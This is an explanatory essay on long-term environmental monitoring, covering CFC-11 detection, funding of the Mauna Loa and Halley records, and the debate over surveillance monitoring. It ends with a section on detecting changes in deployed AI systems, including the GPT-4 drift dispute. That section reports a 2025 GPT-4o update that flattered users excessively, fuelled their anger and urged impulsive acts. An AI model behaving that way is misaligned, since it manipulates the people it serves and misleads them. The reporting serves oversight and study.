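An alarm for one kind of change can become less sensitive when another kind occurs. Bourazas considers a CUSUM rule for detecting increases that gives a false alarm every 200 readings on average. If the process shifts down by a quarter of a standard deviation, the average wait for an alarm rises to about 970 readings. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation doubles, the alarm goes off after about 15 readings, and users may wrongly conclude that the average has risen.

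The methods also assume that the noise keeps its usual size and autocorrelation, which is how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. In the ozone example, raising the autocorrelation from 0.3 to 0.8 lengthens the record needed from 26 years to 44. Natural swings in some records, such as river flows, may last for decades, and a short record can't show whether a slow change is a trend or part of a swing. Cohn and Lins (2005) observe that people seldom argue about the size of a trend in water or climate records, but that its statistical significance depends on subjective assumptions about the underlying process. Halme and Koivunen warn that even small departures from the assumed model can badly weaken a method that is optimal in theory.

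People can partly guard against missing a change by running several rules at once. Factories often use Shewhart's rule for large jumps alongside CUSUM for small, lasting shifts. Separate rules for the average, the variability and each season would catch more kinds of change, but every extra rule adds false alarms, so the thresholds have to rise to compensate. Choosing rules is harder for language models. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) notes that no single score covers everything worth monitoring and that behaviour may keep shifting after a change. People should also plot the readings and look for patterns that no rule was designed to detect.

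## How did air samples expose CFC-11 production that no country had reported?

The discovery of the ozone hole put pressure on governments to give up CFCs. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty they agreed in 1987, production of CFC-11 had to end worldwide by 2010. Each country reports its own production to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), and these reports are the main evidence of whether it complies. Reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero from 2006.

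CFC-11 would keep escaping for decades after production stopped. In 2008, old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of it, a stock that scientists call the bank. As the bank emptied, less would leak each year, so scientists projected that the amount in the air would fall 1.5 to 2 times faster after 2002. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration instead fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012. The decline then slowed to 1.0 part per trillion a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

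CFC-11 was still becoming scarcer throughout. Someone watching only for an increase in the air would have seen nothing wrong.

### From concentration to emissions

Ultraviolet light in the stratosphere destroys roughly 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year. Scientists can therefore work out emissions from a simple balance:

change in the amount in the air = emissions − loss

loss = amount in the air ÷ average lifetime

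Montzka and colleagues used an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years for CFC-11, which means 1.74% of the gas is lost each year. Between 2002 and 2012 the air held about 6 million tonnes on average, so about 104,000 tonnes were lost each year. But the total fell by only 0.85% a year, or 51,000 tonnes, so emissions must have replaced the other 53,000 tonnes.

The team's own model divides the atmosphere into three boxes, one for the lower air of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere. It gives CFC-11 emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 for 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13%. By the later period, the amount destroyed each year had fallen to about 98,000 tonnes because there was less of the gas in the atmosphere. The atmospheric total declines each year by the amount destroyed minus the amount emitted, so the 25% rise in emissions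 and the smaller loss together slowed the decline from about 51,000 tonnes a year to about 31,000.

CFC-11's lifetime in the atmosphere could be anywhere from 43 to 67 years. Using 52 years in the calculation above raises the estimated emissions for the first period from 53,000 to 64,000 tonnes. It raises the later figure by nearly as much, so the increase between them hardly changes. The nitrogen in Keeling's reference gases similarly shifted the Mauna Loa measurements but hardly changed the rise they showed.

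Instrument drift was a greater risk. From 2008 to 2012, CFC-11 fell about 0.2 parts per trillion a year faster in measurements from one type of NOAA instrument than in those from the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), an international network. By the same balance, that difference equals about 5,000 tonnes of emissions a year, more than a third of the increase the team later reported. The gap became negligible after NOAA revised its calibration scale in 2016. All three of NOAA's measuring systems also recorded the slowdown, including one that NOAA kept consistent over time with a separate set of gas cylinders.

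The difference in CFC-11 levels between the hemispheres also pointed to new emissions. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere and takes about a year to mix into the southern, so the north always has slightly more. After 2012 that difference grew by 50%.

The other pattern appeared at Mauna Loa. In autumn, some of the air that reaches the mountain has passed over eastern Asia and carries industrial gases such as HCFC-22, a refrigerant, and dichloromethane, a solvent. The levels of these two gases had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

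### Winds, old foam and by-products

A change in the winds could also have slowed the decline. Air that has lost some of its CFC-11 in the stratosphere gradually sinks and dilutes the air below. If less of that air came down, the concentration near the ground would fall more slowly even if emissions stayed the same.

Montzka and colleagues tested this with two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere, using recorded weather. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated CFC-11 concentration fell too quickly and the difference between the hemispheres didn't grow, so winds alone could not explain the measurements. But when they added the full estimated increase in emissions, the simulated concentration fell too slowly, and repeating the 2012 winds every year removed most of that mismatch. Unusual winds had therefore slowed the decline somewhat, and the three-box estimate had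 included their effect as emissions. The team concluded that its estimate might be up to 50% too high, which would leave a rise of as little as 6,500 tonnes a year.

The other obvious explanation was leakage from the bank, the CFC-11 still held in old foam. If the production reports were accurate, the share of the bank that leaked each year would have had to double in about 15 years. Demolishing buildings does release CFC-11, but the increase should have started in the rich countries that used most of it in the 1970s, and American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. A later statistical analysis, *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts*, found that leakage could account for emissions until about 2013. Unreported production may therefore not be needed to explain why the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 failed to speed up before then. Leakage could not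 account for the increase in emissions afterwards.

Factories can also make CFC-11 by accident when they produce other chemicals, but the team expected the amounts to be small and thought manufacturers would capture most of the gas. The remaining explanation was new production that nobody had reported.

### Tracing the plumes

Scientists can learn little about where a gas came from by sampling the well-mixed air at remote stations. To find the source, they needed stations close enough to industrial regions to catch pollution plumes before they dispersed.

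AGAGE and its partners had such stations in eastern Asia, Europe, North America and Australia. In 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had found signs of falling emissions everywhere except eastern Asia. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, the spikes in CFC-11 at Gosan, in South Korea, and on the Japanese island of Hateruma grew after 2012.

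The team then used weather data to simulate how air had travelled to the two stations. In an invented example, the usual level is 230 parts per trillion and a plume raises it to 250. If the simulation shows that a region emitting 1,000 tonnes a year would add 2 parts per trillion in that wind, the excess of 20 implies emissions of about 10,000 tonnes a year. Researchers can't tell from one plume which part of the region the gas came from, but with thousands of readings in different winds, they can look for the map of emissions that best fits all of them.

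CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, which was 40 to 60% of the estimated global rise. In the best fit, most of this increase came from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

Nobody could locate the source of the rest of the rise. A new source in much of Africa, South America or southern Asia would have raised the global average without sending recognisable plumes to any of the stations. Some of the unexplained rise may not have existed, since winds might account for up to half of the apparent global rise. In an article for The Conversation (2019), the researchers acknowledged that the networks had shortcomings in detecting regional emissions and called for more stations.

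Measurements of carbon tetrachloride, which manufacturers use to make CFCs, provide some support for the location. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia*, a 2018 study, found signs of a new source of the gas in Shandong after 2012. One would expect this if someone there had started making CFC-11, although carbon tetrachloride also has legal uses.

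### Inspections and falling emissions

The measurements could not identify the factory, or even the industry, that was the source of the emissions. In 2018, reporters from the *New York Times* and investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, looked into it on the ground and reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11.

China then inspected its factories. At treaty meetings in 2018 and 2019, its representatives confirmed that inspectors had found banned substances, and they reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production plants. But the amounts found were very small compared with those inferred from air measurements, according to a press release on idw from Empa, a Swiss research institute.

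Emissions still fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, according to NOAA (2021). That brought the total to 52,000 tonnes, about where it had been before 2012. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, again used the stations at Gosan and Hateruma to track the region where the rise had been found. The timing suggests that enforcement, or the fear of it, stopped much of the production, even though the seizures were far too small to explain the fall.

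China accounted for 60% of the decline, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Major Climate Win* (2021). That would be about 11,000 tonnes, leaving 7,000 from elsewhere. The remainder is only weak evidence that the unlocated emissions were real and stopped at about the same time, because the global figure has an uncertainty of 6,000 tonnes either way.

People disagreed about how much the extra emissions mattered. EFCTC, a European trade body for makers of fluorine-based gases, calculated that they had added only about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery even if they continued at that level. Montzka and colleagues calculated that the emissions had slowed the decline of chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22%. Both figures can be right, because the first compares the emissions with the total amount of chlorine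 and the second with how fast chlorine was declining. The second matters more for the ozone layer's recovery, which depends on chlorine declining steadily for decades.

The damage didn't end in 2019, because much of the illegal CFC-11 went into foam that will leak for decades. Estimates of how much the unreported production had added to the bank, the CFC-11 still held in foam and other products, by the start of 2020 range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. That wide range shows how little air measurements reveal about production when most of the CFC-11 stays sealed inside walls and refrigerators.

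### What outsiders could and couldn't do

NOAA's staff could fill flasks in Hawaii without China's permission. They also didn't need to suspect anyone, because they had been collecting the same samples at the same sites for years. American polluters appear to have avoided monitoring by choosing which days to pollute, but a CFC-11 producer could not have done this, because CFC-11 released on any day spreads around the world and ends up in the samples.

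NOAA is part of the US government, which is a party to the treaty, so it is a less independent monitor of American emissions than of Chinese ones. Agreement with AGAGE's separate measurements therefore matters more for American emissions.

The official reports were still useful. A large enough bank could release 67,000 tonnes a year without any new production, so the emissions became evidence of illegal production only when scientists compared them with reported production of nearly zero and with what the bank could plausibly release.

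CFC-11 emissions started rising around 2013, but the first paper didn't appear until May 2018, and a year later another traced much of the increase to eastern China. Measurement noise was probably not the main reason for the delay, because the uncertainty in the global average for a single year corresponds to only 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes of emissions, much less than the rise. It was harder to show that winds weren't responsible, especially with a strong El Niño in 2015 and 2016. In simulations of 2017, winds had much less effect, but CFC-11 concentrations were still declining slowly.

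### Later gaps between reports and measurements

Air monitoring has since revealed other unexpected emissions. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports, from NOAA and AGAGE data, that emissions of HCFC-141b, which replaced CFC-11 in many foams, began rising again in 2017. Emissions of three other CFCs have fallen less than reported production implies. In *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, Bourguet and Lickley (2024) link these emissions mainly to the manufacture of newer refrigerants. They estimate that making one of these refrigerants, HFC-134a, accounted for about 90% of CFC-113 emissions.

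These emissions may be legal. The treaty exempts CFCs and similar gases that factories use up as raw materials, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate that emissions from such uses will delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. Air samples can show that the official total is wrong, but not whether the cause is a secret factory or a permitted one that leaks more than the rules assumed.

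At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, governments discussed the continuing gap between measured and reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls. They asked their scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged, but did not require, countries to share emissions estimates based on air measurements, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The full 2026 ozone assessment by UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization, which will update the figures for all these gases, is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

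Regional coverage has improved in places. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used two sites in Zhejiang province, one of them on a university campus, that detect emissions from parts of eastern China better than Gosan does. But a station inside a country needs that country's cooperation, whereas air could be sampled on Mauna Loa without the cooperation of the country being monitored. In Kigali, the parties considered adding stations in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on the operating arrangements for host countries. They postponed the decision while the existing network was already losing capacity, as Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports.

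## Why is long-term monitoring hard to fund, and are its critics right?

A monitoring programme needs money every year, and in most years it finds nothing new. If an official has to find savings, closing a station that costs $500,000 a year saves that money at once. Any harm comes years later and falls on everyone, so the official's own agency bears almost none of it. If the readings have been steady, closing the station may even seem harmless.

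Skipping a single year of monitoring is also easy to justify, because a short gap barely affects the estimate of a long trend. But officials can make the same argument the next year, and by then the trained observers may have found other jobs.

Selling the readings rarely works, because anyone can use a published measurement without paying for it. In 2011 the American company Earth Networks announced with Scripps that it would build 100 greenhouse-gas stations. By 2013 it was running 25, and its president said it had no real customers, according to Scientific American's article *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. Climate regulations that might have created demand for the data had stalled in Washington.

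### Carbon dioxide and its funders

The Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record began with temporary funding. The historian Spencer Weart explains in *The Discovery of Global Warming* that no agency was likely to support such research in the mid-1950s. Then the world's governments provided a large sum for the International Geophysical Year. Carbon dioxide was a low priority for the organisers, but they had enough money to spare a little for it.

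Congress cut budgets in 1964, and the programme shut down for a time. The monthly record has no values for February, March or April of that year. Scripps Institution of Oceanography says the measurements would have ended then if Keeling hadn't pushed hard to keep them. At about the same time he had to give up continuous measurements at the South Pole, although staff there kept collecting air samples in flasks.

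Officials at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research, came to regard Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements as routine. In his memoir *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth* (1998), Keeling described how governments that had once funded research driven by scientists' curiosity now wanted results, often on a timetable. The officials had a point, because an agency with a fixed budget for discovery can't pay forever for every measurement that a discovery makes worth repeating. NOAA, founded in 1970, seemed better suited to the work.

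Through the 1970s and 1980s, NSF and NOAA officials tried to give NOAA full responsibility for measuring carbon dioxide worldwide. Keeling's programme was in the greatest danger in the early 1980s, when the Department of Energy joined the effort, but the department later rescued the programme by funding it.

Even then, officials required a "mandated convergence" between the programme and NOAA, and they wanted two new discoveries a year from the records. Nobody can schedule discoveries like that, and Keeling's findings about the northern growing season and carbon uptake took more than 35 years of readings.

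His son Ralph took over the record and the struggle to fund it. Until about 2010, NSF and the Department of Energy together gave him around $700,000 a year for carbon dioxide measurements. After NSF stopped paying, he cut staff and continued on about $350,000 a year, or roughly $27,000 for each of 13 sites. Scripps appealed to the public for donations in July 2013 and again on Twitter that October, but received only a few small contributions.

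Ralph Keeling's record of atmospheric oxygen, which he began in 1989, was in more danger. Burning fuel uses up oxygen, so by measuring oxygen alongside carbon dioxide, scientists can work out how much carbon dioxide goes into plants and how much into the ocean. NOAA had no equivalent record. NSF had stopped supporting the oxygen work in 2009, and Keeling's NOAA grant was about to run out. NOAA's own monitoring division had lost 12% of its budget since 2011 and had closed ten sites.

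### Halley's quiet years

In the early 1980s the British Antarctic Survey was also looking for savings, and it considered ending ozone measurements at Halley. Spring ozone there was already falling, but many of the readings were still in Shanklin's backlog. The record seemed to show no change partly because the Survey had not paid enough people to examine the data it was collecting.

If the Survey had stopped measuring ozone in 1981, Shanklin would have had the long baseline and perhaps two Octobers with low ozone to compare with it. Farman might well have dismissed them, as he did when there was only one.

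### The American budget requests for 2026 and 2027

The largest current funding dispute is over NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. The laboratory runs the baseline observatories and maintains the World Meteorological Organization's reference scale for carbon dioxide, so networks in other countries depend on it for calibration.

On 30 June 2025 the Trump administration published a detailed budget request for fiscal year 2026, which began that October. Eos (2025) reported that the request contained no money for climate research and would have eliminated NOAA's research office. *BalancedWx Special*, a newsletter, quotes the passage that lists the Global Monitoring Laboratory for closure, along with its sites in Alaska, Hawaii and American Samoa.

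NOAA's communications director, Kim Doster, said in Axios' *New NOAA document spells out further deep Trump cuts* (2025) that the request left ample resources for protecting lives and property while cutting bureaucracy and "politically driven programs that dilute our impact".

Congress rejected most of the administration's proposal. The House Appropriations Committee approved an amendment barring the administration from closing NOAA laboratories, according to E&E News' *House panel protects NOAA labs, research from Trump cuts*. The final law, passed in January 2026, gave NOAA $6.1 billion. That was $1.6 billion more than the administration had asked for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). Congress kept the research office but moved some of its programmes to the National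 Weather Service.

The law didn't guarantee that the money would arrive. Many of the laboratory's scientists work for the University of Colorado, which NOAA pays through a grant. That funding ran out on 24 March, according to the newsletter *White House releases FY27 budget*, and the White House budget office had not released the next $4.28 million, about 0.07% of what Congress had given NOAA. The university warned that the staff would go on unpaid leave after 15 May.

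The budget office released the money on 16 April. Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing* describes furloughed staff returning to work, but CU Boulder's *University statement on NOAA GML funding* (2026) says the university rescinded the furlough notices. The university's version is more likely, because the furloughs weren't due for another month. However, the university also said that work was "resuming", so the pause had evidently interrupted some of it.

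By then the administration had published its 2027 request, which again proposed eliminating the research office. The House Science Committee (2026) puts the request at $4.54 billion, $1.1 billion less than in 2026. Others put the cut at $1.6 billion, and the difference is roughly the $507 million NOAA received in 2026 from an earlier infrastructure law. The stated aims were to simplify management, bring research closer to operations and concentrate on public safety.

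NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, defended the plan at a House hearing on 28 April. *Lawmakers Warn Proposed NOAA Budget Cuts Would Gut Research, Undermine Forecasting* (McKenzie, 2026) reports his argument that applied research would move to the Weather Service and that no area would really be abandoned, although most grants to universities would end. This may be a fair description of the plans for weather research, but it doesn't fit the Global Monitoring Laboratory, because the same request would end all funding for NOAA's climate laboratories.

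The case for the request is serious, because an agency responsible for public safety has to choose what to fund, and a carbon dioxide reading from Hawaii won't help warn anyone of a flood next week. Most of the objections at the hearing were also based on immediate practical benefits. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the full Science Committee, worried about flood-warning research after the 2025 disaster in Texas. Democrats spoke of hurricane forecasts and coastal jobs. Politicians find it easier to defend programmes whose loss voters would soon notice, and baseline monitoring is seldom one of them.

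The House Appropriations Committee approved its own bill for 2027 in May. The Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026), dated 28 July, says the bill would keep the research office with 2% less money and tell NOAA not to close its laboratories. The 2% is an average over the whole office. *House panel OKs funding bill with NOAA, science cuts* (Picon, 2026) describes the bill as slashing climate research, and dissenting members objected specifically to the reduction for climate laboratories.

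In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a more generous draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which gives NOAA $6.2 billion. Gerard (2026) reports in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents to fund federal weather* that it too rejects eliminating the research office. In early December 2026 Congress had not agreed on a final bill, and temporary funding expires on 11 December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation warns in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that any language to stop the administration from delaying or redirecting the money is also unsettled.

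### The case against monitoring without a hypothesis

Some critics of monitoring are scientists who want more conservation. In *Monitoring for conservation* (2006), James Nichols and Byron Williams of the US Geological Survey argued that many wildlife programmes waste money on "surveillance", or merely watching for change. They wanted "targeted" monitoring, in which scientists state rival explanations in advance and collect the data that would best distinguish between them.

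Critics object to surveillance partly because it takes too long. Suppose biologists count a population once a year, the counts vary by 20% for unrelated reasons, and the population loses 3% of its original size every year. By the formula for detecting trends, they would need about 18 years of counts for a 90% chance of detecting the decline, and by then more than half the animals would be gone.

The biologists would still not know the cause. Over 18 years the climate, the predators and the farming nearby may all have changed, and a correlation with any of them would be weak evidence. So they would have to start a second study to find out what to do. Nichols and Williams thought it better to start with the likely causes, especially when managers could test them by changing something.

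An invented example based on duck hunting shows how this works. One model assumes that hunting adds to the number of ducks that die, and it predicts 7 million ducks next spring. A second assumes that most of the ducks shot would have died anyway, and it predicts 8 million. The survey finds 7.2 million, with a standard error of 0.5 million. If the errors follow a bell curve, the support that the survey gives each model is proportional to

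L = exp(−z² / 2)

where z is the gap between the prediction and the count, in standard errors. For the first model z is 0.4 and L is 0.92. For the second z is 1.6 and L is 0.28. If the managers had considered both equally likely, they should now give the first a probability of 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.28), or 77%, and set a lower hunting limit. Under surveillance, the same count might have told them only that the population hadn't changed significantly since last year.

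Colin Legg and Laszlo Nagy went further in *Why most conservation monitoring is, but need not be, a waste of time* (2006), arguing that many programmes have no clear goal and too little data to detect a change that matters. They considered such programmes dangerous as well as wasteful, because people believe that somebody is keeping watch.

Even a programme that detects a decline can fail if nobody has agreed what to do about it. Biologists followed the decline of the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small Australian bat, for about 15 years. In July 2009 the government approved an attempt to breed it in captivity, but the team sent to catch the bats found only one and could not catch it. Nobody has detected the species since that August. David Lindenmayer, Maxine Piggott and Brendan Wintle argued in *Counting the books while the library burns* (2013) that programmes should decide in advance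 which readings will trigger action.

### How much of the criticism applies?

Gary Lovett and colleagues replied to such criticism in *Who needs environmental monitoring?* (2007). They agreed that some programmes are badly designed but argued that the good ones have been indispensable to science and policy, and they asked governments for steadier funding. They also listed seven habits of effective programmes, including continuing to examine and interpret the data, which would have helped at Halley. They conceded a good deal to Nichols and Williams by including another habit, designing the programme around clear scientific questions.

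Gene Likens, one of Lovett's co-authors, helped found the Hubbard Brook study in New Hampshire. Scientists there began collecting rain in 1963 to find out how nutrients move through a forest. They answered that question and also discovered that the rain was unexpectedly acidic.

Two years later, in *Adaptive monitoring* (2009), Likens and Lindenmayer proposed that scientists start with questions they can answer, a model of how the ecosystem works and a sound statistical design. As scientists learn more, they may change the questions, add measurements or adopt a better method, but they must not break the continuity of the core record. In practice, that means running old and new methods side by side before switching, as Scripps did with its analysers.

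The two sides agree that people should not collect numbers without a plan, but they disagree about whether the plan must include a hypothesis about what will change. The history of ozone counts against requiring one. Scientists had a good hypothesis but still looked at the wrong height and in the wrong season. A targeted programme designed in 1978 would probably have spent little on October readings in Antarctica. The flask samples that exposed illegal CFC-11 production also came from a network that its staff had set up without suspecting anyone.

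But the ozone story also supports Nichols and Williams. Halley's readings could not show why ozone was falling. The 1987 aircraft campaign settled the question by testing rival theories, which is the kind of targeted research Nichols and Williams recommend, though it cost far more than a Dobson instrument.

Atmospheric gases are also unusually easy to monitor. Carbon dioxide and CFCs mix so well that a few remote stations can represent the whole world. A count of birds in one wood is a poor guide to numbers in the next, and there are thousands of species to choose from. Mauna Loa's success is therefore weak evidence that a wildlife survey with noisy counts and no fixed method would succeed. Before funding any programme, people can at least calculate what size of change it could detect and how soon. Much of Legg and Nagy's criticism is that nobody had done this.

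Wintle, Michael Runge and Sarah Bekessy treated the choice between surveillance and targeted work as an investment problem in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns* (2010). In their model, surveillance can be worth paying for if it is more likely than targeted work to find something unforeseen, and if that finding would be worth much more than the results of the targeted work. As a rough illustration, a programme that costs $700,000 a year costs $35 million over fifty years. If a discovery is worth $10 billion, such programmes break even when one in 286 makes a discovery. If it is worth $100 million, about one in three must do so.

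Nobody seems to know how often long-term monitoring succeeds. People cite Mauna Loa and Halley because those stations found something, and few write histories of records that went unused. Brent Hughes and colleagues reported in *Long-term studies contribute disproportionately to ecology and policy* (2017) that longer studies attract more citations and appear more often in policy reports than their numbers would suggest. That could be because long studies are more useful, or because funders tend to keep the useful ones going.

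A fair count would start from a list of programmes made before anyone knew the results, such as all the stations set up for the International Geophysical Year. The Antarctic ozone stations are a small example. Shanklin found no conclusive record apart from Halley's, so a station could easily fail to demonstrate ozone loss even where the loss was the largest on Earth.

Such a count would also depend on when someone made it. In 1980, Halley's ozone record would have counted as a failure because it had more than 20 years of readings and no important trend. If the Survey had stopped the readings then, the record would still count as a failure today. Some of the records that showed no important trend may have ended too early, and others served as baselines for other people's comparisons.

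### Ways to keep a record going

Scripps lost half its budget when NSF's support ended, but the measurements continued because it had a second funder. A second funder offers this protection only if the funders decide separately. In the early 1980s, when three agencies coordinated their plans, Keeling had almost nobody else to ask for money. Scripps lists among its lessons that better coordination between agencies doesn't necessarily help the programmes they pay for.

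A second programme is a stronger safeguard, and it also catches errors. Keeling argued that NOAA's programme might have problems of its own one day, so two sets of measurements were justified at one place on Earth. Because his job was at risk, an official in 1980 could reasonably have taken this as special pleading, but by 2025 the government was proposing to close NOAA's programme. NOAA had accepted the case for two programmes long before then. NOAA's *Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* calls the redundancy crucial, and in 2013 NOAA director Jim Butler said the agency could not simply absorb the Scripps stations, because the value of two networks lay in their independence.

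Scripps is not fully independent of NOAA, though, because it keeps its Mauna Loa instruments at NOAA's observatory. If NOAA closed the site, Scripps would have to find another way to maintain the building, road access and power supply, or move.

Monitoring programmes based at universities and at government agencies have different weaknesses. Scripps argues that a university can get money from many sources, train students and improve its instruments. It got favourable reviews from other scientists more easily than steady money, because agencies kept changing their priorities. An agency can support a much larger network with permanent staff, but a single decision can threaten all of it, as the 2026 request did. The Boulder laboratory combines both arrangements, which made it more vulnerable in April 2026. Congress had funded the agency, but the university's scientists still depended on a grant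 that the White House could hold back.

Philanthropy has helped a little. In 2014 Eric and Wendy Schmidt gave the Scripps carbon dioxide programme $500,000 over five years, which covered less than a third of even its reduced budget. A year earlier, Ralph Keeling had said he thought a private donor would want to see stable government support first, which would make the programmes that most need donors the least likely to attract them. An endowment would remove the need for yearly funding decisions. At a return of 4% after inflation, about $9 million would pay $350,000 a year indefinitely.

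To keep his measurements funded, Charles David Keeling relied most on tying them to active research. Sundquist and Keeling name his tenacity in finding continuous funding as another of the three themes of his career, and he could keep asking for money because he kept publishing. This approach also benefits the data, since people who use a record for their own research have a reason to notice its faults. But it depends heavily on one determined person, and funders can come to demand discoveries on schedule.

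In November 2022, lava from the Mauna Loa eruption crossed the only road to the observatory and cut its power line, stopping the Scripps and NOAA instruments at the same time. No funding arrangement could have kept the power on. Having two separately funded teams did not prevent the interruption, because both were on the same volcano. The record continued because both programmes could set up instruments within weeks on a nearby mountain high enough to sample the same air.

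Halley had no such neighbour. It stands on a floating ice shelf, and in early 2017 the British Antarctic Survey finished towing the station's buildings 23 km inland, away from a growing crack. By then another crack had appeared. The Survey could not be sure of rescuing people during the dark months, so it left the station empty for the winters of 2017 and 2018, and the ozone record has a two-year gap. Staff still came in summer, but the ozone hole forms in September and October, before they arrived. The Survey has since equipped Halley to take measurements through the winter without staff.

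## How can outsiders tell that a deployed AI system has changed?

Anyone who monitors an AI system from outside depends on the company that runs it for access, whereas NOAA's staff could sample the air for CFC-11 without the producers' permission. Outside monitors have to work out from the system's answers alone whether anything has changed.

### What can change behind the same name

The answers depend on the model's weights and on everything the company has built around them. Without changing the name, a company can do any of the following:

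- Train the model further, or put a different one in its place.
- Store the weights with less numerical precision.
- Edit the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users usually don't see. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on the social network X got a modified system prompt. Its developers blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.
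- Adjust the safety filters, separate programs that block some requests and answers.
- Route some requests to a different model.
- Replace the serving software or the hardware.

The usual checks on an online service would miss all of these because they measure only whether it responds and how fast. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that an endpoint can look healthy by those measures while its answers shift enough to break the software that relies on them.

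Answers also vary when the system hasn't changed. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments, and the software usually picks each one at random in proportion to its probability. The probabilities also fluctuate slightly, because a server processes many customers' requests together and the batch size affects how the server rounds its sums.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

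By the summer of 2023, many enthusiasts had suspected for a couple of months that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same questions. One task was to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June version skipped the reasoning and usually just wrote "No".

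Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that behaviour is different from capability. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, which takes months and which companies never repeat for their largest models. Companies then adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent. Fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it, so a model that fails at a task one month may still be able to do it with a different prompt.

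Narayanan and Kapoor also found that all 500 numbers tested in the first version of the paper were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, both versions were guessing, and the only difference was which answer they guessed.

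Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, and the 84.0% and 51.1% come from this revised test. A model that always answered "prime" would score only 50% on it, which seems to contradict the objection. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Someone who answered "composite" for numbers with those endings and "prime" for everything else would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March.

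That match doesn't prove that GPT-4 took the shortcut. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March explanations and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the answers correct. But Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that in explanations like these, GPT-4 listed the possible factors without doing the divisions.

The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the fall came from the June version's failure to follow that instruction. This is strong evidence that GPT-4's behaviour drifted, but weak evidence that it lost an ability. Showing the loss would have required trying other prompts that might still bring the ability out. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, said it was very difficult to tell whether GPT-4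 was getting better or worse in general.

The distinction between a model's capabilities and its behaviour may matter little to customers. Chen and colleagues marked GPT-4's code as a failure if it would not run exactly as written, and the June version often added text around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this unfair because nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. But they agreed that a change in a model's behaviour can break a product built on an endpoint, even if the model's capabilities are intact.

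### A flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it did not proactively announce the update.

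A few of OpenAI's own expert testers were the first to notice a change. They felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The formal evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. The small number of users who had tried the new version also seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

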